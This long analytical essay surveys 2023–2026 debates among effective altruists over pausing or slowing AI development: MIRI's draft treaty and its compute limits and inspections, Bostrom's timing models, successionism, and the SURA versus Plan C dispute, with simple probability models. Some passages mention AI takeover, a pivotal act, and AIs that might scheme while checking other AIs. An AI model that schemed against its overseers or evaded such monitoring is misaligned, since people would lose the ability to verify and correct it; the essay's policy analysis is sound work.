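The Future of Life Institute published its call for a prohibition on superintelligence the following month. Governments would lift the ban only once scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and only if the public strongly supported going ahead. Unlike the six-month pause the institute had called for in its 2023 letter, the ban has no end date. Under the second condition, the public could refuse even a superintelligence that scientists considered safe. The statement does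 not specify who would measure either kind of agreement, or how much would be enough.

Some people in AI safety who feared superintelligence would not sign. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a LessWrong post from that October, tried to persuade them. Plan 1 is to stop the race by international agreement and build superintelligence safely later. Plan 2 is to make superintelligence go well even if the race continues. The post argued that a person could work on Plan 2, think Plan 1 unlikely to succeed, and still say publicly that it would be good if it happened. It also argued that Plan 2 received so much more money that even people who put more hope in it might conclude that an extra donation to Plan 1 would do more good.

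One commenter listed reasons that sincere people might still not support a pause: a long one might become unstable, its rules might stifle useful innovation, and governments might not agree to one until they had seen a frightening demonstration. These are objections to particular ways of stopping, so whether they apply depends on the ban's terms.

### What a treaty would require

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of MIRI's technical governance team, drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that any country could join. The two would form its executive council, each with a veto, and a technical body would run inspections.

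The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, because nobody can reliably predict before training what the model will be able to do.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer hands over its code and data for review. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run on site, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list. |
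| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, unless the technical body makes an exception, for example for medicine or self-driving cars |

People could keep using existing models, but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations. The limit is deliberately low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best of its time, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 30 times the limit.

To enforce these limits, inspectors have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into registered sites. Training a model, 16 such chips perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so reaching the ceiling would take them

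10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6 × 10⁷ seconds

or about two years. Anyone cheating with a cluster too small to register would therefore make slow progress. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can find sites with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect fewer than 100 to be difficult. New chips are easier to follow, since a single company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced ones.

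At the registered sites, inspectors would use cameras, measure electricity consumption and rerun some of the declared work to check that the owners had described it accurately. They could also require slow cables between chips, which allow people to run a finished model but make it very hard to train a new one. Any chips they could not check would have to be switched off.

The most contentious part is a ban on research into better training methods for general-purpose AI and into better AI chips. The draft needs this ban because improved methods cut the computation required for a given capability by about a factor of three each year. After five years the reduction would be a factor of 3⁵, or 243, so a model that once took 10²⁴ operations would take about 4 × 10²¹, which the same 16 chips could perform in three days. Without the ban, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers,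 which Scher and colleagues reject as morally undesirable. They would instead have inspectors interview researchers, keep track of where they work, and offer asylum to whistleblowers. This may be feasible because the leading companies employ only around 5,000 technical staff, but a handful of people working on a completely different kind of AI could escape notice.

A country that suspected cheating could demand an explanation within five days. The council could then order an inspection, and the accused country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. If a violation continued, members would try sanctions and then, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on the computers, whether or not the violator had joined the treaty. The attacking country would have to announce what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

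The rules would be easiest to enforce against small countries. Since the council orders inspections only by consensus, the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues therefore expect each to rely heavily on its own spies and satellites, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in nuclear arms control.

The treaty has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have solved problems for years and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project under global monitoring. A country could leave after a year's notice, but would have to surrender or disable its large clusters first, and could still face force if it then pursued superintelligence.

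Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would give up useful AI, end the United States' lead and create powers that a government could abuse. They think the AI race is more likely than the treaty to end in tyranny, because ten people or fewer might control an aligned superintelligence. They also admit that no government was willing to sign in 2025.

One of their technical assumptions is already doubtful. They wrote that existing models did not clearly seem able to advance AI research much just by running, so inspectors could concentrate on training. A year later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models. If it is right, inspectors will also have to check what people use finished models for, which is harder and more intrusive.

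### Saving the pause

The argument that society might get only one chance to pause, raised in the Forum's 2023 debate, is most closely associated with Carl Shulman, a researcher long active in effective altruism. He used it to explain why he had not signed the 2023 letter, but said he might feel differently about a binding agreement backed by all the great powers.

Even if an early pause did some good, Shulman would have put it "quite far down the list" of things to ask of politicians, because it would use up so much political capital. He preferred that people work intensely on alignment and that governments become able to supervise companies and limit reckless corner-cutting between rivals. Supervision would also help against coups, misinformation and bioterrorism, so it would be worth having even if misaligned AI turned out to be a smaller danger than he feared.

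A simple model shows the strength of the argument about timing. Suppose that society can pause only once, for a fixed period. Let r be the chance of getting a pause now, q the chance of getting one later by saving it, and k the number of times faster AI research will then be moving. Waiting holds back more progress on average if

kq > r

If k is 10 and r is 20%, waiting is better as long as q is above 2%. So people who accept that only one pause is possible, and that they will recognise the right moment for it, should usually wait.

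Elmore rejected the first assumption. In an EA Forum thread about Shulman's argument, she called the idea of a single shot "asinine", because support for a pause would grow as people became familiar with it. On her view, asking for a pause now raises q. Scher and colleagues give reasons to expect q to fall if nobody acts: chips are spreading, governments may build secret data centres, and developers could pass the point of danger without knowing it.

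Campaigners have asked for a pause for more than three years without making the idea taboo, and members of Congress have introduced a bill for one. This supports Elmore's view of the effects of asking for a pause. It does not show whether an actual pause would rule out a later one, because no government has yet imposed a pause.

Elmore accused another participant in the thread of wanting permission to stay with a "corrupt" strategy, and a moderator asked her to step back. She replied that her posts had received "snobby discouragement" ever since she began campaigning for a pause, and that she would stop commenting.

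### Fear of backlash

Other effective altruists worried about how campaigning would affect the field of AI safety. Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, feared that the field would become like the parts of environmentalism that oppose nuclear power and carbon capture. He thought activists who assumed that alignment was hopeless might turn against the most productive research because it made people feel better. A reader replied that it was just as easy to tell the opposite story, in which researchers could make steady progress too slowly to matter while drawing talent into AI companies. Environmental campaigns, the reader added, had helped move hundreds of billions of dollars into clean technology.

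By 2026 the argument was about whether to build a popular movement. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that such a movement would try to please everyone and end up dropping extinction risk from its agenda. Crowds turn out against data centres or for child safety. He also thought a badly run movement could waste the field's reputation for expertise and the public's vague support for regulation. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, replied that Congress would pass AI laws anyway, and that organised groups would determine what was in them.

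In a 2025 poll, the public ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. Each side can cite that result, because campaigners against extinction need allies, but those allies may give up the issue in exchange for other goals.

The protests were small. In March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people joined the Stop the AI Race march in San Francisco, where Soares spoke. Three weeks later, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence.

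Some organisations were already nervous about heated language. The Center for AI Safety had parted with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, just over two weeks after he started, when clips emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the wording. Transformer argued that organised politics gives angry people a better outlet than violence, and that climate campaigning had grown for decades without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. One attack cannot show whether warnings of extinction make violence more likely, but it gave cautious organisations another reason to keep their distance.

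### The quarrel over strategic speech

In a 2026 post on X, Rob Bensinger of MIRI criticized how effective altruists had handled AI. He first faulted them for giving money and talent to two leading AI companies. He then accused them of choosing their words for effect instead of saying what they believed.

His main example was an uneven standard of proof. He argued that Dario Amodei and people around Open Philanthropy assumed alignment was under control until someone proved otherwise, but assumed governments could not cooperate until someone proved they could. In his view, they then felt free to do things that made cooperation harder. In ordinary engineering, he wrote, the builder has to show that a bridge is safe. He also accused them of playing down their fears to save their influence for a better moment, and pointed out that governments readily ban frightening technologies.

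Scott Alexander replied that the charge of concealment was untrue. Karnofsky had publicly said he would pause if it were up to him. Amodei had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25% and said he wished there were five to ten more years before AGI. They did not say that every plan except a pause was hopeless, because they did not believe it. Alexander also doubted that any past ban had covered something as valuable and as far advanced as AI.

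He then turned the accusation on MIRI, which he thought could have been more strategic itself, since it had introduced DeepMind to its funders and helped interest Altman and Musk in AI. He supported campaigning for a pause as one of several desperate plans, but thought MIRI and some PauseAI members were sabotaging the others. He wrote that without safety-minded people in the companies, the world might have gained a couple of years but then faced the same danger with less capable alignment teams and no leading executive warning politicians.

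A third participant, who knew Open Philanthropy's former AI staff well, thought both men were confused. The participant wrote that Bensinger's description partly fitted Anthropic's leaders but not the Open Philanthropy staff, who had studied misalignment for years and considered AI takeover more likely than Amodei did. The participant also thought Alexander was wrong about sabotage, and that critics at MIRI said false things about effective altruists out of anger, not as part of a plan to undermine them.

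Alexander's quotations answer the claim that these people hid their fears, but not Bensinger's more important point about proof. A person can speak openly about a 25% chance of disaster and still demand much stronger evidence for a treaty than for a training run.

Olvera, who works in AI safety and found the movement through its work on poverty, had the opposite suspicion. After many conversations, she believed that most of the "loud minority" privately thought the danger was smaller than they said publicly, and that they spoke with certainty to spur people into action. Neither she nor MIRI can show how many people say one thing in private and another in public.

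### Who paid for the campaigns

Elmore told EA Forum readers that Open Philanthropy would not fund PauseAI US "for political reasons". *Plan 1 and Plan 2* says it is unclear whether Open Philanthropy opposed an international halt or was merely uncomfortable with ideas so far outside the mainstream. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn largely funds, had given PauseAI US some small early grants but nothing in its main round in late 2024.

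Individuals filled part of the gap by giving PauseAI US $100,000, more than a third of what it needed for 2025, which implies a yearly budget below $300,000. Its largest known grant came later from the Future of Life Institute, which is not one of the movement's main funders. The institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a recommended grant of $200,000, published in May 2026. PauseAI UK had money only until the middle of 2026, and the international organisation only until October.

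MIRI was better off. At the end of 2024, it projected spending of $5.6 million for the year and had reserves for about two more years (MIRI 2024). Even that budget was small beside Open Philanthropy's $40 million call for technical safety research in 2025, which was two hundred times the Future of Life Institute's grant to PauseAI US. By the movement's own test of neglectedness, pause campaigns looked like a good use of money. Donors who turned them down had to believe that the campaigns were very unlikely to succeed or would do harm.

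## The case for building superintelligence

Most of the people campaigning against superintelligence want someone to build it eventually. MIRI said it would be a tragedy if nobody ever did, and Toby Ord counted a permanent freeze on technology as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration but also suggest that genetically engineered geniuses could one day guide the world through the transition to superintelligence. Few people in or near the movement want to rule out superintelligence forever. In the EA Forum's informal poll, 5 of the 39 voters didn't want anyone ever to build even AGI.

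People who share this premise can still differ by centuries on when to build superintelligence, largely because they disagree about whose lives count. Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" counted everyone who might ever live, while advocates of building soon usually count only people alive now.

### What a delay costs people alive today

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of humanity. Suppose that an aligned superintelligence would end nearly all of these deaths as soon as it arrived. A pause of d years would then cost the lives of about 0.75d% of the people alive at its start. To save more of them than it cost, it would have to cut the risk of extinction by more than

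0.75 × d percentage points

To be justified, a five-year pause would have to cut the risk by 3.75 percentage points, for example from 20% to 16.25%. At that rate, a cut of one point justifies a wait of sixteen months. "Astronomical Waste" argued that the same cut justified a wait of ten million years.

The rule is slightly too strict, because a superintelligence could save the people who die during a pause only if its launch went well. If launching today carried a 50% risk of extinction, half of those people would have died anyway, and a five-year pause would need to cut the risk by just under two percentage points to be justified. Waiting is therefore easier to justify when superintelligence is more dangerous.

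Most of the other assumptions favour haste. The calculation assumes that cures would reach everyone at once, including people in countries that still lack basic medicines. It also gives no weight to people who are not yet born, and even a little weight changes the answer. If a thousand people will live in the future for each person alive today, and each counts for a hundredth as much, extinction is eleven times as bad. The harm from a short delay hardly changes, so a five-year pause needs to cut the risk by only about a third of a percentage point to be justified. The calculation favours delay in one way, by leaving out the possibility that war or an engineered pandemic could kill a great many people during the pause when a safe superintelligence might have prevented it.

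### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom's 2026 paper gives the most detailed version of this argument. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and Russian roulette, because people who decline to play are safe.

He first considers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

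(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that Bostrom thought superintelligence worth pursuing despite "a non-zero chance" of human extinction. That description makes Bostrom's simple model sound much milder than it is. One reader of the paper objected that the same calculation would justify killing 97% of humanity today so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom himself says that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately, and some of his later models account for this reluctance.

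The more useful models include the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The table shows the optimal wait in Bostrom's basic version, depending on today's risk and how much of the remaining risk researchers remove each year.

| Risk removed each year | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
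| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Slow progress gives people little reason to wait, and fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary. His formula amounts to launching once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, m₁ is the rate with it, and r is the rate at which the risk falls. If researchers remove 10% of the risk each year, the formula gives about 19%, so a world that starts at 20% hardly waits.

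That result depends heavily on m₀, which Bostrom sets at 2.5%, more than three times the actual death rate, because his model keeps the rate constant and a constant 2.5% gives the right remaining life expectancy of 40 years. Real death rates start lower and rise as people age, so the model exaggerates how many people would die in the first years of a pause. At 0.75%, the formula gives a launch risk of about 6%, and the eight-month wait becomes about eleven years. Today's population would age during those years, so a rate of 1% may be fairer, which gives a wait of eight to nine years. Even someone who cares only about people alive today could therefore support a much longer pause than the table shows.

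Bostrom next considers people who care less about the distant future, expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good, and dislike gambling with the years they already have. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, they would do best to wait 8.4 years and launch when the risk is about 21%.

His advice about pausing comes from a further model, in which safety research speeds up once AGI exists because researchers can test the real system and get help from it. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for less than four months and then at 25% a year for another year, which reduces it by almost half in total. The best choice in the model is to pause for those sixteen months, whether the risk starts at 20% or 50%. If AGI would otherwise be five years away and people could bring it forward, the best choice is to build it immediately and pause then, a policy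 Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The burst of progress is an assumption. If MIRI is right that nobody can safely test the first system able to defeat humanity, building that system sooner just leaves less time to prepare.

The best date also differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom thinks a policy that gives priority to the worst off should move faster. A treatment for ageing developed without AGI would be a reason to wait much longer. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, a fifty-year delay would carry less risk of death than a ten-year delay does now. Bostrom's conclusions depend on how likely such a treatment is, but he doesn't estimate this.

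In a note above the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that the paper leaves out important factors, including the effect on future generations, and that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Barnett and Mechanize

Matthew Barnett, who warned in the 2023 Forum debate that a pause might last too long, later argued openly for developing AI quickly. He thinks delay deprives people alive now of longer and richer lives. He also challenges the utilitarian case for patience, which rests on the assumption that a future controlled by unaligned AIs would be nearly worthless. He argues that such AIs might be conscious and have preferences, and that utilitarians have no obvious reason to think humans would fill the universe with more wellbeing than AIs would. If he is right, losing control to AIs might still be terrible for the people alive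 at the time, but it would no longer outweigh every harm caused by delay.

In April 2025, Barnett founded the company Mechanize with Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who had also worked at Epoch AI. It builds simulated workplaces where AI companies can train and test their models, and its stated aim is to automate the whole economy.

The news angered many effective altruists. Open Philanthropy had been a major funder of Epoch, and people worried about AI relied on Epoch's figures as neutral evidence. Critics complained that donors who wanted to make AI safer had helped give training and reputations to people who now meant to speed up its development. AI companies could already read Epoch's published research, so the founders mainly took their expertise and reputations with them. Donors had faced a similar problem with OpenAI, since people who understand AI well enough to make it safer can usually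 also make it more capable.

The founders have argued that full automation is inevitable and that people can choose only how soon it comes. This is hard to reconcile with Barnett's fear in 2023 that laws might hold back advanced AI for a very long time.

The argument about living people is a better defence of the company. Bringing a safe superintelligence forward by a month would save about five million lives. On the simple rule, that is worth doing as long as the haste adds less than about a sixteenth of a percentage point to the risk of extinction. Nobody can measure a change that small, so neither the founders nor their critics can show whether the company's work passes the test.

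### Would a pause ever end?

By autumn 2026, opponents of a pause were putting more weight on the danger that it would become permanent. In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) considers never building superintelligence worse than even a moderate existential risk. The post attributes progress in AI to better chips and rising investment. Investment depends on momentum, and markets are "easily spooked", so a pause would probably bring an AI winter, a long period with little money or interest. AI would then advance only through the slow improvement of chips.

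Investment might well collapse, but that would not make the pause permanent. Suppose that spending on AI fell by 99% and never recovered, while the price of computation kept halving every two and a half years, the rate that Belrose assumed in 2023. The smaller budget would buy as much computation as the old one after

2.5 × log₂(100) ≈ 17 years

Chips might improve more slowly without AI companies to buy them, though better training methods would shorten the wait. A seventeen-year wait would be a serious loss for people alive now, about an eighth of whom would die in that time, but it is very different from never building superintelligence. Earlier AI winters, in the 1970s and around 1990, both ended.

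Nicholas Decker, an EA-adjacent economics blogger, had a different reason to expect a pause to be permanent. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) argues that nobody will ever know that alignment is solved, because people would have to rely on AIs to check other AIs, and the AIs doing the checking might be scheming too. He concludes that calling for a pause until alignment is solved is "really a call for an AI stop". Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of the sponsorship.

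Decker ends with an example that weakens his argument. He writes that nobody can prove that two people mean the same thing by a word, but they still manage to communicate and have to be content with a problem that is "solved enough". Governments could likewise lift a pause without proof that the safety problem is solved, once it is solved enough. In its statement, the Future of Life Institute asks for broad scientific consensus, which is much less than proof, although scientists might still take decades to reach it.

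Bostrom's explanation of how a pause could become permanent is more persuasive, because it doesn't depend on a market crash or an impossible standard of proof. He compares society to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. If each generation of leaders is fairly young and healthy, each will gain by waiting a few more decades. He expects competition between developers to prevent this unless one dominant developer or an international body controls the timing. His warning therefore applies most strongly to the kind of pause that campaigners prefer, a treaty covering every country. Such a treaty would be the hardest to cheat on, but it would also leave no rival to force a decision.

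Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a halt to AI development is unlikely to last for an extremely long time. If superintelligence would be so wonderful, she writes, people are unlikely to forget about it. She compares the worry about a permanent halt to that of a person on fire who refuses to be put out for fear of never getting warm again. She also asks why people today should sacrifice so much to keep later generations from making the decision.

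The disagreement is about probability. Suppose that a pause would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%, and that never building superintelligence would be as bad as extinction. If c is the chance that the pause never ends, it is worthwhile as long as

(1 − c) × 90% > 80%

or c is below about 11%. Anyone who thinks humanity could have a good future without superintelligence can accept a higher chance of permanence. Nobody has good evidence for a value of c, since no government has paused AI, but an argument that only makes permanence conceivable is too weak to defeat a pause that would bring such a large reduction in risk.

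### AIs as heirs

Some utilitarians would also count the welfare of AIs, if AIs turn out to have feelings. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the EA-funded Center for AI Safety, argued in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026) that this belief tempts people at AI companies to gamble with human survival. The essay is about total utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest total wellbeing, whoever has it. If AIs could get more happiness than humans from the same energy, and could exist in far greater numbers, the theory would favour giving them the resources even if humans went without. Two months later Williams extended the charge to the whole movement, calling it "too open to handing the future to AI".

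Hendrycks is right that total utilitarianism can favor human extinction. He discusses *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom that considers giving 99.99% of resources to very happy AIs and 0.01% to humans. If wellbeing is proportional to resources and this future has a 50% chance of coming about, a strict total utilitarian would accept certain human extinction to raise the chance of a happy AI future to 50.01%. But utilitarians could keep humanity alive by giving up only one ten-thousandth of what they value, and anyone with the slightest doubt about the theory has reason to do that.

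The people Hendrycks names have mostly written something milder. Shulman and Bostrom claim that total wellbeing would be much greater in a world populated by such AIs, but the division they describe includes humans. Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian philosopher, goes further and wants to give control to "philosophically reflective AIs", because he thinks they are more likely than humans to answer moral questions correctly. This could end in extinction, but he proposes it as a way to reach a nearly ideal world. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, has written that a takeover by humans might be worse than one by AI, but as Hendrycks acknowledges, he was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not with democracy.

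The people who have spoken most calmly about human extinction come from outside effective altruism. The computer scientist Richard Sutton said that "we should not resist succession" and that extinction would be acceptable if humans were holding the universe back. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has dismissed efforts to protect humanity from AI as "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense", according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). Hendrycks classes both men as accelerationists, who value intelligence and complexity more than wellbeing.

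Hendrycks considers utilitarians the greater threat because he thinks there are more of them in the industry. He cites Andrew Critch, a Berkeley researcher, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals would accept extinction because AIs would be morally superior, and about 5% because AIs would be fitter to survive. These are one person's estimates for the whole industry. David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in evidence published by openparliament.ca, that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity, but he also listed money and the fear that someone else would build it first as motives. Hendrycks also points to friendships and marriages between effective altruists and Anthropic's leaders. These ties show that ideas could spread, but not what anyone believes. He concedes that perhaps none of these people would endorse extinction.

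Effective altruists disagreed about the essay. *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a post on the EA Forum, recommended it as a fair portrait. One reader replied that wanting happy AIs is a poor reason to build superintelligence before solving alignment, because a misaligned system would pursue arbitrary goals and might make nobody happy, human or AI. This is a strong reply to the idea that total utilitarians must be reckless. Their theory gives enormous weight to the long-run future, which is why Bostrom's 2003 argument put safety so far ahead of speed, but his 2026 case for moving faster sets digital minds aside and considers only people already alive. Barnett is the main exception, because he doubts that a misaligned future would have no value.

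Hendrycks proposes an alternative to utilitarian impartiality called Eigenism, in which people care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. One reader defended impartiality by arguing that it would have condemned slavery even though slave owners disliked that conclusion, so an unwelcome result doesn't prove a principle wrong. Another pointed out that a table in the paper on Eigenism seems to give a family dog about three-quarters of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined.

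Émile Torres, a long-standing critic of longtermism, argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that the debate about AI successors misses a more common view, held by many people who reject replacement by AIs. They still want transformed humans, with minds merged into machines or copied onto computers, to replace the biological species. Whether that counts as extinction depends on whether a person survives being copied. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are open to copying minds, show that people can welcome a future beyond biological humanity and still oppose building superintelligence now.

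## Autumn 2026: calls to slow down and the dispute over stopping alone

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Days later Dario Amodei, who runs the company, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", asking the industry to slow down. On 5 October Coxon testified to a New York City Council committee about the risks and regulation of AI, according to a photo caption in Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026). For the rest of the autumn, effective altruists and rationalists argued over what people who feared superintelligence should do if their rivals would not stop.

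### Slowing down without stopping

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, explained Amodei's title as a call to "coordinate to slow AI progress". Byrne (2026), in *Who Aligns the Aligners?*, quotes Amodei as still believing that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth, though he called the risks serious. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to halt because it did not want to stop while its competitors continued. A coordinated slowdown would avoid that problem because no company would have to fall behind.

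Byrne, a lawyer, saw no evidence that AI would destroy humanity or that state control was the right answer to the danger. He wrote that one could just as easily argue the government should force Anthropic to release its models' weights. But anyone who thinks the danger is real has a reason to prefer state control, because nobody can recall weights once they are public.

Other critics suspected that AI companies were exaggerating the danger to make their products sound powerful, to distract people from present harms, or to get smaller rivals banned. Alexander replied that the companies' leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts with no ties to the companies were just as worried. He cited a 2024 survey by Grace and others of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly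 permanent loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

The survey is good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear, but it does not show whether the wish for profit affects how they respond to it. Nick Couldry took up that question in an article in Jacobin. He thought talk of models running out of control pointed to computing power "driven solely by profit-seeking", a problem the industry finds harder to admit.

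On 30 November Amodei published a sequel, which disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by six weeks. In it he rejected a stop or a pause. Someone can consistently want a slowdown but oppose a pause, because during a slowdown researchers keep getting newer models to study, and there is no sudden jump in capabilities when it ends. But a slowdown has to be large to gain much time.

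The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, replied that the risk would become very small only with years of slowdown and probably an international deal. If dangerous systems are two years away at the present pace, delaying them by six weeks requires slowing development by about 5%, while delaying them by three years requires slowing it by 60%. Companies might manage the smaller slowdown by themselves, but before making the larger one, they and their governments would want proof that the others were doing the same.

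### Two plans and a slogan

On 31 October, a month before the sequel, Scott Alexander published "Against SURA" on LessWrong. He divided the possible strategies into Plan A, which is to work for a global pause in AI development, and Plan C, which covers everything else, especially what to do if no such pause comes.

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes Plan C. Under this plan, companies that take alignment seriously, which Alexander calls "alignment-pilled", race to widen their lead over those that don't. When AI is about to become dangerous, they agree among themselves to pause and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it just before the others catch up. This is close to what Alexander called a surgical pause in 2023.

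SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Alexander coined the name for a view he opposed, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition. It makes demands on three groups:

- Companies that take alignment seriously must stop, whether or not they expect the race to continue without them.
- Employees who take it seriously should quit, whether they work on capabilities or alignment, and even if they think their company is better than its competitors.
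- Countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect other countries to race on.

According to the definition, people who hold this view also have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". Much of the later argument was about whether anyone held the view in that form.

In his answer to Buterin, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander said his first choice was a mutual pause that included governments, and his second was a pause among the companies most worried about alignment. He objected to telling those companies to stop when nobody else had agreed to stop.

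He also said, in Mowshowitz's summary, that SURA broke with the community's traditional strategy of supporting a global pause while preparing for a world without one, and that it had become the consensus among rationalists and effective altruists. But before 2023 hardly anyone worked for a global pause, though many people would have welcomed one. The movement put its money and careers into alignment research, a seat on OpenAI's board, and jobs at AI companies, all of which Alexander now calls Plan C. The letters of 2023 made Plan A a public demand. Campaigners such as Holly Elmore then began to ask why people who wanted AI companies to stop were working for them.

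Mowshowitz, an EA-adjacent blogger who writes about AI, denied that there was any consensus for working only on Plan A. The little polling that exists supports him. In an informal EA Forum poll, most respondents accepted working at AI companies in some role, which SURA rules out for anyone worried about alignment.

### Alexander's argument in numbers

Alexander argued that the two plans need different things. A global pause needs an alarmed public, informed politicians and technology for checking that other countries have stopped. Plan C needs leading companies with good alignment teams and managers who listen to them. If worried employees quit and worried companies stop, the public may take more notice, but whoever is left in the lead will care less about safety. Alexander thought a global pause unlikely, so he expected much of humanity's chance of survival to come from Plan C.

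A simple model makes the trade-off clearer. Let q be the chance of a global pause, a the chance of survival with one, and c the chance of survival without one. The total chance of survival is

qa + (1 − q)c

Suppose, purely for illustration, that q is 10%, a is 90% and c is 50%. The total is 9% + 45% = 54%, and five sixths of it comes from worlds without a pause. Now suppose that a wave of resignations makes the leading companies less careful and cuts c to 45%. To break even, the resignations have to double the chance of a pause to 20%:

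0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 45% = 54%

More generally, if an act lowers c to c′, the chance of a pause has to rise by at least

(1 − q)(c − c′) ÷ (a − c′)

Nobody can measure these inputs, but the formula shows which ones people are arguing about. Throughout the table, q is 10% and a is 90%, and the act is assumed to cut the chance of survival without a pause by a tenth.

| Survival without a pause, before the act | After the act | Chance of a pause needed to break even |
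|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 10.5% |
| 20% | 18% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 45% | 20% |
| 80% | 72% | 50% |

Someone who shares MIRI's pessimism is near the top of the table. They think Plan C has so little chance of working that damaging it does almost no harm, so even a slight rise in the chance of a pause justifies the damage. Someone who thinks careful companies will probably succeed should accept the same damage only for an enormous rise in that chance. Alexander recognised this, and listed the belief that alignment is nearly hopeless without a pause among the assumptions that would justify SURA. Mowshowitz respected that belief but was not fully convinced of it. He agreed with Alexander that people this uncertain should want both plans to go well, and called this Alexander's best point.

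The result also depends on a, the value of a pause. If a is only 60%, because the pause might be short or end in a sudden jump, the chance of getting a pause would have to rise from 10% to 40% to make up for the same five-point loss. The AI Futures Project's estimate is relevant to a because a pause of a few months would not justify a figure like 90%.

Mowshowitz also complained that Alexander's argument left out outcomes other than a global pause and an all-out race. One such outcome is Alexander's own second choice, a pause among the leading companies. Suppose this pause would give a 70% chance of survival and could not happen without the resignations. The resignations would then break even by creating an 18% chance of it, even if they brought a treaty no closer. Adding this outcome makes SURA look better, but only if the worried companies are still among the leaders when they make the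 deal.

### How much of a lead is there to lose?

Plan C depends on careful companies having a lead they can use up. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) says Anthropic is already following a version of this plan. Anthropic would build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause to do alignment research until its lead runs out, and then build superintelligence and carry out a "pivotal act", a single decisive step that would make the world safe from other AI projects. CA23 thinks the strategy is deeply flawed, partly because Anthropic will probably have a lead of less than a month when it would need to pause.

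Under Bostrom's most hopeful assumption, safety research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year just after AGI arrives. One month at that rate would cut a 55% risk to about 50%, and three months to about 41%. On these figures, a company that gave up its whole one-month lead would lower the chance of survival by about five percentage points, the same loss as in the example above. A lead this short weakens both sides' arguments, because careful companies would lose less by stopping than Alexander feared and Plan C would do much less good than he hoped.

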